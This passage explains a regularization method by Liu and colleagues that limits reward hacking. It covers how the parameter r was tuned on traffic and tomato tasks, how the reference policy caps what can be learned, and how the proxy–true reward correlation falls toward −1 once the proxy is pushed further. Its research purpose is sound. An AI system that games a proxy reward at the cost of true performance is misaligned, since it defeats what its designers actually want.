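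Liu and colleagues had no direct way to choose r, so they trained with several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The choice strongly affected performance. On the traffic task, they tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Values of 0.3 and 0.4 beat the reference policy, while 0.5 did slightly worse and 0.1 much worse. On the tomato task, only values from 0.2 to 0.6 beat the reference policy.

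The reference policy also limits what the program can learn. If every reference lap brakes at least 100 metres before a corner, the divergence is in theory infinite for a policy that brakes at 80 metres, so the bound gives no guarantee for that policy, even if the fastest lap requires it. In practice, a neural network estimates the frequency ratios. Liu and colleagues found that the older method had trained this network too little, so its policies still visited some situations that the reference policy never had. Better estimates prevent this, but they also make it harder for the program to learn any improvement that depends on such situations. The method can also miss improvements that use only what the reference policy already does. In the five-output example, always producing c gives the highest true reward, 0.90, but the method selects the mixture because its guarantee is better.

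A designer who can check the new policy's true performance may adopt it as the next reference and repeat the process. The designer then needs to measure the correlation again, because it depends on the policy as well as the proxy. Under the mixture of c, d and e, the correlation has fallen from 0.93 to almost −1, and any further gain in the proxy would lower the true reward.
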